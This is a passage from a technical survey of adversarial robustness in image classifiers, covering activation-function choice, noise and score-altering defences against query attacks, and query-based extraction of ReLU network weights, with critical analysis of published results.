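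The gain looks real, though perhaps smaller than reported. Yu and colleagues trained each network only once and presumably picked the value 7 from the same results, but chance is unlikely to explain gains of about three points for all three functions. Their ReLU baseline may have been slightly weak. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list a ResNet-18 from DAJAT's designers at 52.48%. If that network uses ReLU, as a ResNet-18 normally does, the best adjusted function beats it by 2.3 points, compared with 3.4 points over Yu and colleagues' baseline.

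### Why 4 to 10?

The explanation that Yu and colleagues offer is less convincing than their measurements. They argue that too much curvature makes the loss change sharply with the weights, which other researchers have linked to poor results on new data. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, the second derivative of the loss with respect to a weight leading into a hidden node is

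(v · σ′(z) · x)² + (f − y) · v · σ″(z) · x²

where x is the input that the weight multiplies, v is the node's outgoing weight, f is the network's output and y is the correct value. A large σ″ can make the second term large, especially while the error f − y is large, as it often is in adversarial training. But the formula doesn't single out any best value. For that, Yu and colleagues measured sharpness in trained networks and found it lowest between 4 and 10. They took those measurements on networks with ordinary training, so the link to adversarial training is indirect.

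They also argue that too little curvature limits what the network can compute. That can't be literally true of their own family, because changing α only rescales the function:

σ_α(z) = σ₁(αz) / α

A Swish network with α = 14 computes exactly the same outputs as one with α = 1 whose first-layer weights and hidden biases are 14 times larger and whose output weights are 14 times smaller. Changing α therefore doesn't change which functions the network can represent, so it must matter because it affects which of those functions training produces. The best range for α probably depends on the size of the starting weights and on any penalty for large weights, so a network with unusual settings might need a different α.

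Robust accuracy also depends on things other than curvature. ELU, which is exponential for negative inputs, had the lowest robust accuracy of all the functions tested (43.11%), even though its maximum curvature of 1.0 is closer to the best range than GELU's.

### A comparison that favoured ReLU

Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) compared eleven activation functions in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* and concluded that ReLU was usually the best choice. They trained a modified ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD examples and noisy images, but tested the activation functions only with FGSM at 8/255. They also added Gaussian noise to the test images after the attack, which did not account for it. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, more than three times the attacker's budget per pixel.

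The table compares their results with those of the other two CIFAR-10 studies, all for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. Mish is another smooth function, similar to Swish. Dang and colleagues trained once with a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, and once with a rate that fell during training.

| Activation | Maximum σ″ | Yu and colleagues, AutoAttack | Singla and colleagues, PGD | Dang and colleagues, FGSM, fixed rate | Dang and colleagues, FGSM, falling rate |
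|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 51.37% | 51.06% | 67.96% | 50.67% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 51.69% | 50.15% | 38.25% | 37.54% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 48.75% | 49.62% | 42.80% | 39.63% |
| Swish, α = 1 | 0.50 | 48.08% | 49.41% | 38.85% | 45.45% |
| Softplus, α = 1 | 0.25 | – | – | 49.72% | 58.86% |

The two studies with stronger attacks both found ReLU and GELU more robust than Mish and Swish, and both found that robustness rose with curvature among the three smooth functions. (Yu and colleagues give the maximum second derivative of Mish as 0.362, but its value at zero is 0.64.) The best results of Singla and colleagues for these functions fit the rising part of the later curve, although their work is usually read as favouring low curvature. They never tested a ReLU-like function with a maximum second derivative between 4 and 10.

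The figures from Dang and colleagues don't fit this pattern, and their ranking of activation functions changed with the learning rate. ReLU came first with a fixed rate, but four other functions beat it with a falling rate, with Softplus ahead by eight points. Small changes to training also had implausibly large effects. In another experiment, SELU, a scaled version of ELU, scored 29.89% after training with seven PGD steps and 60.05% after training with 21.

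Some of their other tests clearly failed, because the attack raised the network's accuracy. One network classified 79% of clean images correctly but 83% of DeepFool's examples, probably because the added noise pushed many of those examples back across the decision boundary. When ten simulated computers trained a shared ReLU network, its accuracy was 66% on clean images, 52% under FGSM and 77% under PGD.

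Weak testing can explain why ReLU's 67.96% is so high, but not why GELU kept only 38.25%. A weaker attack should leave accuracy higher, yet this is 13 points below GELU's accuracy under AutoAttack in the other study. Either these GELU networks were less robust or the test noise hurt them, and both causes lie in the set-up rather than the attack. The study also tested only low-curvature versions of the smooth functions. Its Softplus had a maximum curvature of 0.25, far below the range that later worked best.

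### Activations without adversarial training

Smooth activations improve robustness less without adversarial training. In *Robustness as Architecture*, Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025) tested them on models that rate the quality of photographs, against attacks that try to raise the rating. Replacing every ReLU made the models more robust but sometimes made their ratings agree less with people's, and Meleshin and colleagues judged the change not very effective on its own. It helped in some cases when combined with a training-based defence. This fits the argument of Xie and colleagues, who proposed smooth activations as a way to improve adversarial training.

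In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of fully connected networks for intrusion detection, which label internet traffic as harmless or malicious. FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD succeeded less often against ReLU networks than against ELU or tanh networks. They attribute this to gradient masking, because a ReLU node that is off has a gradient of exactly zero, and they consider the masking an advantage. They recommend a ReLU network with one hidden layer and about 30 input features as a substitute for adversarial training.

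If masking is the reason, the recommendation is a bad one, and a query attack could show this. elShehaby and Matrawy didn't run one. They argue that outsiders can't query an intrusion detector, but under their own threat model the attacker has the weights and so could query a private copy.

However, the masking explanation is doubtful. When a ReLU node is off, a small enough change to the input leaves its output at zero, so the zero slope is correct. It misleads an attacker only if a slightly larger change would switch the node on and affect the result. That happens at (−1, −1) in the two-node network, where both nodes are off, but in a wide network many nodes are normally on. PGD generally did better than FGSM in these tests, as expected without masking, and the attacks lowered the shallow network's confidence even when they didn't change the predicted label.

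ReLU's advantage over ELU may therefore be real. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues also found ReLU eight points more robust than ELU, in an evaluation that included a query attack. Images and network traffic are very different, so this result doesn't confirm the advantage for intrusion detectors. Running Square Attack on the detectors, or transferring examples from the tanh networks to the ReLU ones, would test it directly.

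The recommended network's advantage over adversarially trained ones is also hard to interpret. At the largest budget, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against the recommended network and more than half the time against the deeper, adversarially trained ReLU networks. But those deeper networks had four or five hidden layers and used all 123 features, and elShehaby and Matrawy had already found that extra layers and features make attacks easier. A fair comparison would apply adversarial training to the small network.

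### How the gain compares with data, size and training

RobustBench lets researchers compare the benefit of a new activation with that of other improvements. Croce and colleagues restrict it to networks that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and don't solve an optimisation problem for each input. These rules exclude most defences that merely make gradient attacks harder. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the first three rows taken from RobustBench and the last from Yu and colleagues.

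| What changed | Networks compared | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | WideResNet-70-16 from one 2020 paper, without and with extra images | 57.14% → 65.87% |
| Model size | ResNet-18 variant and WideResNet-70-16, from one 2021 paper | 58.50% → 66.10% |
| Training method | WideResNet-34-10, with TRADES (2019) and DAJAT (2022) | 53.08% → 57.81% |
| Activation | ResNet-18 with DAJAT, with ReLU and adjusted Swish | 51.37% → 54.79% |

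More data and a larger network each added about 8 points, and three years of better training methods added almost 5. The best activation added between 2 and 3.5 points, depending on the baseline. It is still worth using because it needs no extra data or larger network. But nobody has shown that these gains are additive, and Yu and colleagues didn't test their functions on the largest networks. The top CIFAR-10 entry, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The best on CIFAR-100 has 42.66%.

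One earlier entry does use a specially designed activation, a version of Swish whose shape the network learns during training. The network, a WideResNet-28-10, has 61.55% robust accuracy. Other adversarially trained networks of the same size on the list range from 54.92% to 67.73%, so the activation doesn't make it stand out.

MeanSparse, which ranks second on both datasets, shows that changes to activations can still mislead a standard test. It takes a network that has already had adversarial training and removes small variations of its internal features around their averages, which creates flat stretches much like those from rounding. According to RobustBench, adding it to the top CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but a gradient attack with BPDA then lowered it to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 42.67% to 44.78% under AutoAttack but fell to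 42.25% with BPDA. In both cases the modified network was slightly less robust than the original.

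## Random noise in hidden layers against query attacks

Most of the defences described so far are meant to stop an attacker who has the weights. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) instead considers a customer of an online service who can send images and read the answers but never sees the network. This attacker learns by comparing answers, so the defence makes each answer slightly unreliable. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to the outputs of one or more hidden layers every time the network runs, and it requires no retraining.

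### How noise spoils a comparison

In the two-node network, the hidden outputs h₁ and h₂ are also the logits. If the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each, the margin of 0.3 at (0.6, 0.5) varies with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The label then changes about once in 90,000 queries, too rarely for an ordinary customer to notice.

When an attacker using a random search such as Square Attack moves the input by (−0.01, +0.01), the true margin falls by 0.06. But the attacker sees only the difference between two noisy margins, and the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.1. The margin therefore appears to rise 27% of the time, and the attacker rejects a step that would have helped. This error rate is 48%, close to chance, when each coordinate moves by only 0.001, and 0.8% when each moves by 0.04.

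So the noise matters only in proportion to the true change in the score. For a small random step, the ratio of their standard deviations is

r = √2 · σ‖g_h‖ / (s‖g_x‖)

Here σ and s are the per-coordinate standard deviations of the defender's noise and the attacker's step. The gradient of the margin is g_h with respect to the noisy layer's outputs and g_x with respect to the input. The √2 is there because both queries contain noise. In their main theorem, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the attacker's chance of making the wrong choice rises with arctan(−1/r). If the network is linear over the step, the chance is exactly arctan(r)/π, which is 25% at r = 1 and 40% at r = 3. It never exceeds 50%, so beyond some point more noise reduces accuracy and adds almost no protection.

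In a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues found that the gradient-norm ratio ‖g_h‖/‖g_x‖ rose after one step towards an adversarial example, which would make the attack's later comparisons less reliable than its earlier ones.

### Noise in the input or in a hidden layer

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) proposed a simpler defence, adding the noise to the image, in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They also concluded that the outcome depends on the ratio of the two noise sizes. With input noise, the two gradients are the same and cancel, so r is √2 · σ/s, and an attacker can reduce it by taking larger steps. When the defender's noise and NES's steps were both 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But larger steps also give a worse estimate of the slope, and on ImageNet, increasing them from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

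When noise is added to a hidden layer, the designer can also choose which layer to use, because the gradients no longer cancel. The best layer is the one where noise disturbs the attacker's comparisons most for each point of accuracy lost. In VGG19, the deeper layers were better than the input by this measure. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two defences on 1,000 ImageNet images, setting the noise so that each defence reduced accuracy on clean images by about the same amount. They used two ReLU networks, ResNet-50 and VGG19, and two transformers, DeiT and ViT. The table gives accuracy after 10,000 queries per image.

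| Network | Clean accuracy, without → with hidden noise | Square Attack, no defence | Square Attack, input noise | Square Attack, hidden noise | NES, input noise | NES, hidden noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% → 78.4% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 40.6% |
| VGG19 | 74.2% → 71.2% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 22.2% | 11.5% | 28.4% |
| DeiT | 82.0% → 79.8% | 0.0% | 66.0% | 69.0% | 67.1% | 65.3% |
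| ViT | 79.2% → 77.2% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 62.9% | 59.2% | 58.1% |

Both kinds of noise help a great deal against attackers who do not account for them. Moving the noise from the input to a hidden layer adds two to four percentage points of accuracy under Square Attack and slightly lowers accuracy under NES on three of the four networks. Only VGG19 clearly benefits, and it benefits even more on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy under Square Attack was 27.1% with input noise and 58.4% with hidden noise.

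Choosing the layer is also harder than the theorem suggests. Nguyen and colleagues report that robustness rises with ‖g_h‖. But VGG19's fifteenth layer, which had a larger gradient than its first, gave lower accuracy under Square Attack with the same amount of noise (50.6% against 56.7%).

*Random Logit Scaling* retested hidden noise and input noise on four networks. Square Attack succeeded on 54% to 78% of images with hidden noise and on 55% to 79% with the stronger of two input-noise settings. Hidden noise reduced accuracy less on three of the four networks, which is a better reason to prefer it than any difference in robustness.

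### The cost of averaging repeated queries

An attacker who knows about the noise can send the same image n times and average the answers, which is EOT done with queries. The average has the same mean as a single answer, but its standard deviation is √n times smaller. This takes n times as many queries. The table continues the two-node example with a step of (−0.01, +0.01), which lowers the true margin by 0.06.

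| Answers averaged per image | Queries per comparison | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 16 | 32 | 0.025 | 0.8% |
| 25 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.1% |

A step four times as large also reduces the error to 0.8% and needs only two queries. A sensible attacker would therefore take the largest steps that still work before repeating queries.

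Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging repeated answers strengthened Square Attack on the CIFAR-10 VGG19, even though the repeats used up queries. With 10,000 queries, the attack left 58.4% accuracy against hidden noise without averaging, and 23.1% when it averaged ten answers at each step. Against input noise, averaging lowered accuracy from 27.1% to 3.2%. Averaging allowed only a tenth as many steps, but the extra steps in the attack without averaging had achieved very little because they were unreliable.

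Qin and colleagues found the same for Square Attack. With a fixed limit of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers to the same query reduced its failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet. For NES on ImageNet, averaging slightly raised the failure rate, from 76.2% to 78.1%. This is probably because NES already averages over many random directions, so querying a new direction reduces the noise about as much as repeating a query and also provides new information.

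Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect, partly because each further repeat helps less. But these diminishing returns follow from the √n rule, and they don't stop the attack from working. When Qin and colleagues tuned both the step size and the number of repeats, Square Attack failed on only 11.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 10.1% of ImageNet images against a defence that added noise only to the input.

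They also argue from theory that even unlimited averaging can't remove the defence's effect. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, who proposed the same defence independently, make a similar point with a single ReLU node. If noise in the input gives the node's sum a mean of m and a standard deviation of v, its average output is

m · Φ(m/v) + v · φ(m/v)

where Φ is the same Gaussian probability as in GELU and φ is the corresponding density. At m = 0 and v = 0.1 the average output is 0.04, whereas the node without noise outputs 0. Averaging thus doesn't recover the original network. But the attacker doesn't need the original network. The service answers with the noisy one, so an image that fools the noisy network on average is all the attacker wants, and repeated queries measure precisely that average.

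The theorems of Qin and colleagues have another weakness. They give upper limits on the number of queries an attacker needs and on the chance of misleading the attacker, but a defender needs lower limits, as Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) point out in *Dashed Line Defense*.

### Random Logit Scaling

Three defences published in 2026 alter the scores a network returns without changing the network itself. This avoids the main drawback of noise, since a designer can change the scores without changing which one is highest.

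*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a random number m, drawn anew for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. Like a steeper ReLU slope in a network without biases, a positive scale leaves the predicted label unchanged. But it changes the ratio between any two probabilities from pᵢ/pⱼ to (pᵢ/pⱼ)ᵐ, so an attacker can't reliably compare answers from queries with different values of m. With m between 0.5 and 10, a step that lowers the two-node network's margin from 0.3 to 0.24 appears to raise it 39% of the time.

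With a max-norm budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, the wider range reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 43% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and to 49% on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Averaging answers again undid much of this reduction. On the ResNet-18, the attack succeeded on 43% of images when it averaged ten answers and on 73% when it averaged 100. Against hidden noise and input noise, it succeeded on about 84% when it averaged 100 answers.

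*Random Logit Scaling* tested only averaging, but another attack may need fewer queries. The random scale would cancel from the difference-of-logits ratio that AutoAttack uses. An attacker can also compute this ratio from probabilities, because the logarithm of pᵢ/pⱼ is the difference between the two logits. If the service returns at least three scores with enough digits, the attacker should need only one answer per image.

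### Dashed Line Defense

An older defence, AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), reshapes the margin so that over part of its range an attacker's improvement looks like a setback. An attacker can beat it by reversing direction whenever progress stops. In *Random Logit Scaling*, this raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 46% to 81%.

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to mislead the attacker in both directions. It divides the range of the margin into intervals, usually of length 6. If the true margin lies a distance d above the bottom of its interval, the service reports a margin that lies above the bottom by either

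1.8 + 0.7d or 1.8 − 0.3d

and switches between the formulas each time d increases by 0.12. Suppose the true margin is 5 and the service reports 0.3, from the falling formula. If the attacker improves the true margin to 3, the service reports 0.9 or 3.9, both of which look worse. The attacker is stuck.

Fu and colleagues tested Square Attack with 2,500 queries on ImageNet networks, along with three variations on it. The table gives accuracy for a WideResNet-50 on images that it originally classified correctly.

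| Attacker's rule | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Turn round when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accept a worse image | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Accept worse images less and less often | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

They treat 60.9% accuracy as the worst case for their defence and describe it as an equilibrium between attacker and defender. But the attack that produced this figure was weak with or without the defence, since it left even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy. They also prove that the ordinary attack is very unlikely to succeed, even with unlimited queries, but the proof covers only an attacker who accepts a step whenever the reported margin falls.

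A more basic problem with the formulas is that an attacker who knows the settings can calculate the true margin from the reported one. The rising formula always gives a value at least 1.8 above the bottom of the interval, and the falling one never gives a value more than 1.8 above it. The attacker can therefore tell which one the service used, although Fu and colleagues say otherwise. A reported margin of 0.3 means a true margin of (1.8 − 0.3)/0.3 = 5, and a reported 3.9 means (3.9 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3. Square Attack could decode every answer this way and proceed as if there were no defence, with no extra queries. None of the four rules in the table decodes the answers. A service could keep its settings secret, but an attacker might well be able to estimate them from the jumps in the reported margin.

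### Gradient confusion

Averaging removes random noise, and a known formula can be reversed. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, try to avoid both weaknesses with a deterministic change that depends on the network's own gradients. For each query, the service computes how every logit responds to every pixel. It then searches for altered probabilities whose margin f̃ seems to fall in a different direction from the true margin f:

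minimise ∇f · ∇f̃, with the probabilities changing by at most 0.5 in total

The label stays the same. The exact problem is circular because the gradient of f̃ depends on the probabilities being solved for. Javeri and colleagues therefore solve an approximation, which adds about 15% to the running time.

With 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Square Attack succeeded on 99% of images when the model had no defence, 47% with Random Logit Scaling, 43% with AAA and 31% with gradient confusion. On an ImageNet ViT, however, AAA did better than gradient confusion, limiting the attack's success rate to 27% compared with 34%.

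They also ran two adaptive attacks on the ViT. One averaged ten answers and succeeded on 24.0% of images. The other reversed direction when stuck and succeeded on 30.1%, which they report as the worst case. Neither improved on the ordinary Square Attack, which had already succeeded on 33.8%. This is unsurprising for averaging, since a deterministic service gives the same answer every time and the repeats only waste queries.

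Designing a better adaptive attack would require knowing why the defence works, which is unclear. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the misleading direction differed from the true one by about 27° on average. Javeri and colleagues reason that an angle of θ degrees makes the attacker misjudge a small step about θ/180 of the time, or 15% here. This error rate seems too low to stall a random search. Because the service solves a separate problem for each image, its answers to two similar images may also differ erratically. If so, an attacker could average over slightly different images, as the attackers of k-winners-take-all did.

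### Attackers who use only labels

Random Logit Scaling, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion all keep the predicted label, so a decision-based attack gets the same answers with or without them. *Random Logit Scaling* and *Dashed Line Defense* both acknowledge this, and Javeri and colleagues did not test such an attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested SignFlip, a label-only attack, against AAA, which in principle also keeps the label. Under this attack, a CIFAR-10 VGG19 kept 6.4% accuracy without a defence and 5.7% with AAA.

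Noise inside the network affects labels mostly near the decision boundary, where these attacks operate. In the two-node example, an input with a true margin of 0.03 gets the wrong label about a third of the time. Under the SignFlip attack, the same VGG19 kept 76.5% accuracy with hidden noise and 86.0% with input noise, so input noise, the simpler defence, worked better here. Each defence lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

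SignFlip did not repeat its queries in that test. Byun and colleagues ran HopSkipJump against input noise on CIFAR-10, with and without a majority vote over repeated labels. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 89.2% of images within 10,000 queries. Noise cut this to 22.7%, and raising the limit to 200,000 queries increased it only to 31.0%. Adding a majority vote, with 20 votes per image and the same 200,000 queries, raised it to 46.6%. Repeating queries therefore helps a label-only attacker too, but the attack needs a very large number of them.

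Label-only attacks generally need many more queries than score-based attacks against undefended networks, and designers of score-altering defences argue that they therefore matter less. But Nguyen and colleagues found that RayS, a label-only attack, did more damage than their score-based attacks, even against defended networks.

### What a service gains

These defences give some protection to a service that hides its weights and limits queries. According to *Random Logit Scaling*, when Square Attack succeeded against undefended networks, it needed an average of 115 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and 74 on an ImageNet ResNet-50. If the attacker has to average ten answers per image, a limit of 10,000 queries allows only 1,000 different images. Sending many near-identical images also makes the attacker easier to spot. The service can add any of the defences to a network it already runs.

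Even then, the protection is incomplete. Against the ResNet-50 with the wider range of random scales, Square Attack's successful attempts averaged 14 queries, so many must have succeeded almost immediately. Altering the scores doesn't help if the attack's initial stripes already fool the network.

These defences also distort the scores for customers who rely on them. Random Logit Scaling raised the average gap between the ResNet-18's confidence and its accuracy from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%. Gradient confusion changed the probabilities on ImageNet by an average total of 0.58, above its stated limit. If customers need only the label, a service could return it alone, so that attackers get no scores.

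Most of the benefit disappears once the attacker has the weights. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the average of the noisy outputs equals the output without noise, and they count an attack as successful if it fools the average. Under these assumptions, every adversarial example for the original network is also one for the defended network, so an attacker can switch off the noise and run PGD, much as Dhillon and Carlini did against stochastic activation pruning. This is even more certain to work against a defence that keeps every label, because the defended network misclassifies exactly the same images as the original. Byun and colleagues acknowledge that their noise is too small to stop white-box attacks and that its protection depends on keeping the parameters secret.

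An attacker without the weights can still do some of the same damage using a good substitute network. Byun and colleagues tested an attack that combines queries with gradients from substitutes, and found that noise alone could not stop it. When they also trained the network adversarially, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 42.4%. Qin and colleagues excluded transfer attacks because attackers rarely have the target's training data, but an attacker can also train a substitute on the labels the target returns.

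Noise looks most useful as an addition to adversarial training, which, unlike noise, moves the decision boundary. In the tests by Qin and colleagues with tuned attacks, Square Attack failed on 49.9% of CIFAR-10 images against an adversarially trained network and on 73.0% when the defender added input noise. The noise could be larger than usual because adversarially trained networks tolerate it better, and adding it lowered clean accuracy by only two more points. If the weights leak, only the benefit of adversarial training remains.

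## Recovering a ReLU network's weights through queries

A defence that works only against black-box attackers depends on the weights staying secret, but a ReLU network's outputs contain information about its weights. Since 2020, cryptographers have been recovering these weights by choosing inputs and studying the outputs, much as they would recover a cipher's secret key. The recovered weights give the attacker a near-exact copy of the network on which to run any white-box attack, whereas a substitute model trained on queried labels only imitates the network. So far these methods work on small networks, under conditions that favour the attacker.

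### Creases and changes of slope

A ReLU network's slope changes only where some node's sum crosses zero. Each node therefore creates a crease in the network's output, which an attacker who can read exact scores can find by looking for a sudden change of slope.

In the two-node network, the first node's sum is 2x₁ − x₂, so its crease is the line x₂ = 2x₁. Suppose an attacker keeps x₂ at 0.6 and queries the margin at several values of x₁:

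| x₁ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

The margin rises by 0.1 per step up to x₁ = 0.3 and by 0.3 per step after that, so there is a crease at (0.3, 0.6). The attacker also varies x₂ and finds that the gradient is (1, −2) on one side of the crease and (3, −3) on the other. The second node is active on both sides, so subtracting the first gradient from the second cancels that node's contribution and leaves (2, −1), the first node's weights.

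In most networks, the change of slope across a crease equals the node's weights times an unknown number, because later layers multiply the node's output before it reaches the score. The number's size doesn't matter, since doubling a node's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Its sign matters because it determines on which side of the crease the node is on. If the real weights are (2, −1), a node with weights (−2, 1) and the opposite bias would produce the same crease and the same change of slope, but it would be on where the real node is off. One crease therefore gives the weights up to scale and sign, and its position then gives the bias up to the same factor.

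Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can compute its outputs for any input, treat them as the inputs to a shorter network, and repeat the process on the next layer. This gets harder with depth, because when a node is off near a crease, the attacker can't measure the weight that connects it to the next layer. They have to find other points on the same crease where that node is on.

### Attacks that use scores

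Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered a network with 128 hidden nodes and about 100,000 parameters from its exact scores, using about 3 million queries. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the network's size. But they generally had to find the signs by trying every combination, and a layer of 256 nodes has 2²⁵⁶ combinations. The first layer is easier, but each later layer in their networks had at most a few tens of nodes.

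*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed this obstacle. The attack starts at a point on a node's crease and moves the input slightly in a direction that changes this node's sum much more than the others', then in the opposite direction. ReLU blocks the change on the side where the node is off, so the output usually moves further on the other side. Some points give the wrong answer, so the attack combines the results from 200 points per node.

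They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 nodes and about 1.2 million parameters, and found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. They demonstrated only the sign recovery and relied on the methods from 2020 for the rest of the attack.

### Attacks that use only labels

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) showed that returning only labels does not, in principle, prevent an attacker from recovering the weights, although the designers of these score-based attacks had described it as a defence. The attack handles only two-class networks, and for n hidden nodes in k layers its computation grows as n · 2^(n² + n + k), which is already about 5 × 10³⁴ steps for ten nodes in two layers. It recovered networks with up to 100,000 parameters in a few hours. However, according to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic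 Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024), those networks had at most four hidden nodes, so nearly all those parameters must have been connections from the input.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues found a much faster method based on the shape of the decision boundary. An attacker who sees only labels can't detect a crease directly, but the boundary between two classes bends wherever it crosses one. Suppose class A's logit in the two-node network has an added bias of 0.2. The boundary then has slope 1 where both nodes are on and slope 0.5 where only the second node is on. It bends at (0.067, 0.133), which lies on the first node's crease. One bend gives the attacker only one point on the crease, so they need another bend on the same crease to draw it. The principle is the same with more inputs, and the attacker has to work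 out which bends belong to the same node.

To find the sign, the attacker walks along the boundary in both directions from a bend and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. That distance tends to be shorter on the side where the node is active. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues report extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden nodes in polynomial time.

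That experiment was not a black-box attack, however, because the program used the real weights to compute the direction of the boundary and to detect when nodes switched. The experiment also left out the time needed to match up the bends. Matching them would have required comparing a million points with one another, which would have taken weeks by the paper's estimate.

### The 2026 attacks

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang et al., August 2026) sped up the matching by computing an approximate weight direction from each bend separately and checking which directions are nearly parallel. The earlier method performs a large matrix calculation for every pair of bends. For 2,000 bends, the new method cut the time from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute.

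Using only labels, they then attacked an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 64 nodes. They recovered the weights of the first two layers and of 26 nodes in the third, up to sign. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image network, in under 13 hours with about 2 billion queries. For a larger network, shaped like the CIFAR-10 one from 2024, they still used the real gradients to find the bends.

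A month later, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) demonstrated the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. Its main advance is a way to find the signs without further queries. A node's weights contribute to the boundary's direction on the side of a bend where the node is on, so over many bends the direction on that side is more strongly related to those weights than the direction on the other side. With 50 bends per node, and exact information about everything else, the method got 506 of 510 signs right in a network with five hidden layers of 128 nodes. The boundary walk got 337 right from the same bends, though the recommended number for that method is 100 to 1,000 per node.

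The complete attack worked on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 nodes. It recovered every node except those that were active for at most 1% of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random noise inputs. Agreement on real images could be lower, because they might activate the missing nodes more often.

The table compares the largest demonstrations.

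| Attack | Output needed | Network | Reported cost | Limits of the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Exact scores | 1 hidden layer, 128 nodes | 3 million queries | Exponential time for signs in general |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Exact scores or probabilities | 8 hidden layers, 2,048 nodes | 32 minutes on 256 cores | Signs only |
| Chen, Dong and colleagues | Labels | Up to 2 hidden layers, 4 nodes | Several hours on one core | Two classes, exponential time |
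| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues | Labels | 4 hidden layers, 832 nodes | Matching time left out | Used the real weights |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Labels | 4 hidden layers, 256 nodes | 11 hours | No signs, less than half of layer 3, none of layer 4 |
| Ito, Miura and Todo | Labels | 6 hidden layers, 96 nodes | 106 billion queries | Rarely active nodes missing |

The last network has only about 14,000 parameters, 1.5% as many as the CIFAR-10 network from 2024.

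### Is the label-only attack really polynomial?

The same three researchers had already challenged the speed claimed in 2024. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) point out that the attack gets information about a node only from inputs where the node switches. In the trained networks they tested, some nodes almost never switched, and the number of queries needed to see one switch grew exponentially with depth.

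The attack can omit a node that is always off, because it contributes nothing to the output, but a node that is always on affects every later layer, and omitting it causes errors that stop the attack. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had called such nodes rare, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues never found one in a trained network.

Ito and colleagues also proposed a remedy for nodes that are always on. Such a node passes along its weighted sum unchanged, so its weights merge with those of the next layer, and the attacker can recover the combination from creases in that layer. The copy is correct as long as the node stays on, which should be enough for an attacker who wants adversarial examples close to ordinary images.

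The objection to the 2024 claim is sound because the claim assumes that every important node switches often enough. How much the objection matters depends on the network. In their own attack of September 2026, Ito and colleagues found no node that was always on.

Ito and colleagues also dispute a later demonstration in which Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues ran their attack without access to the weights. The target was an untrained network with three hidden layers of 32 nodes, perpendicular weight vectors, and biases chosen so that each node was on for about half of the inputs. Ito and colleagues argue that this design makes the signs far easier to find than in a trained network.

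### Practical limits

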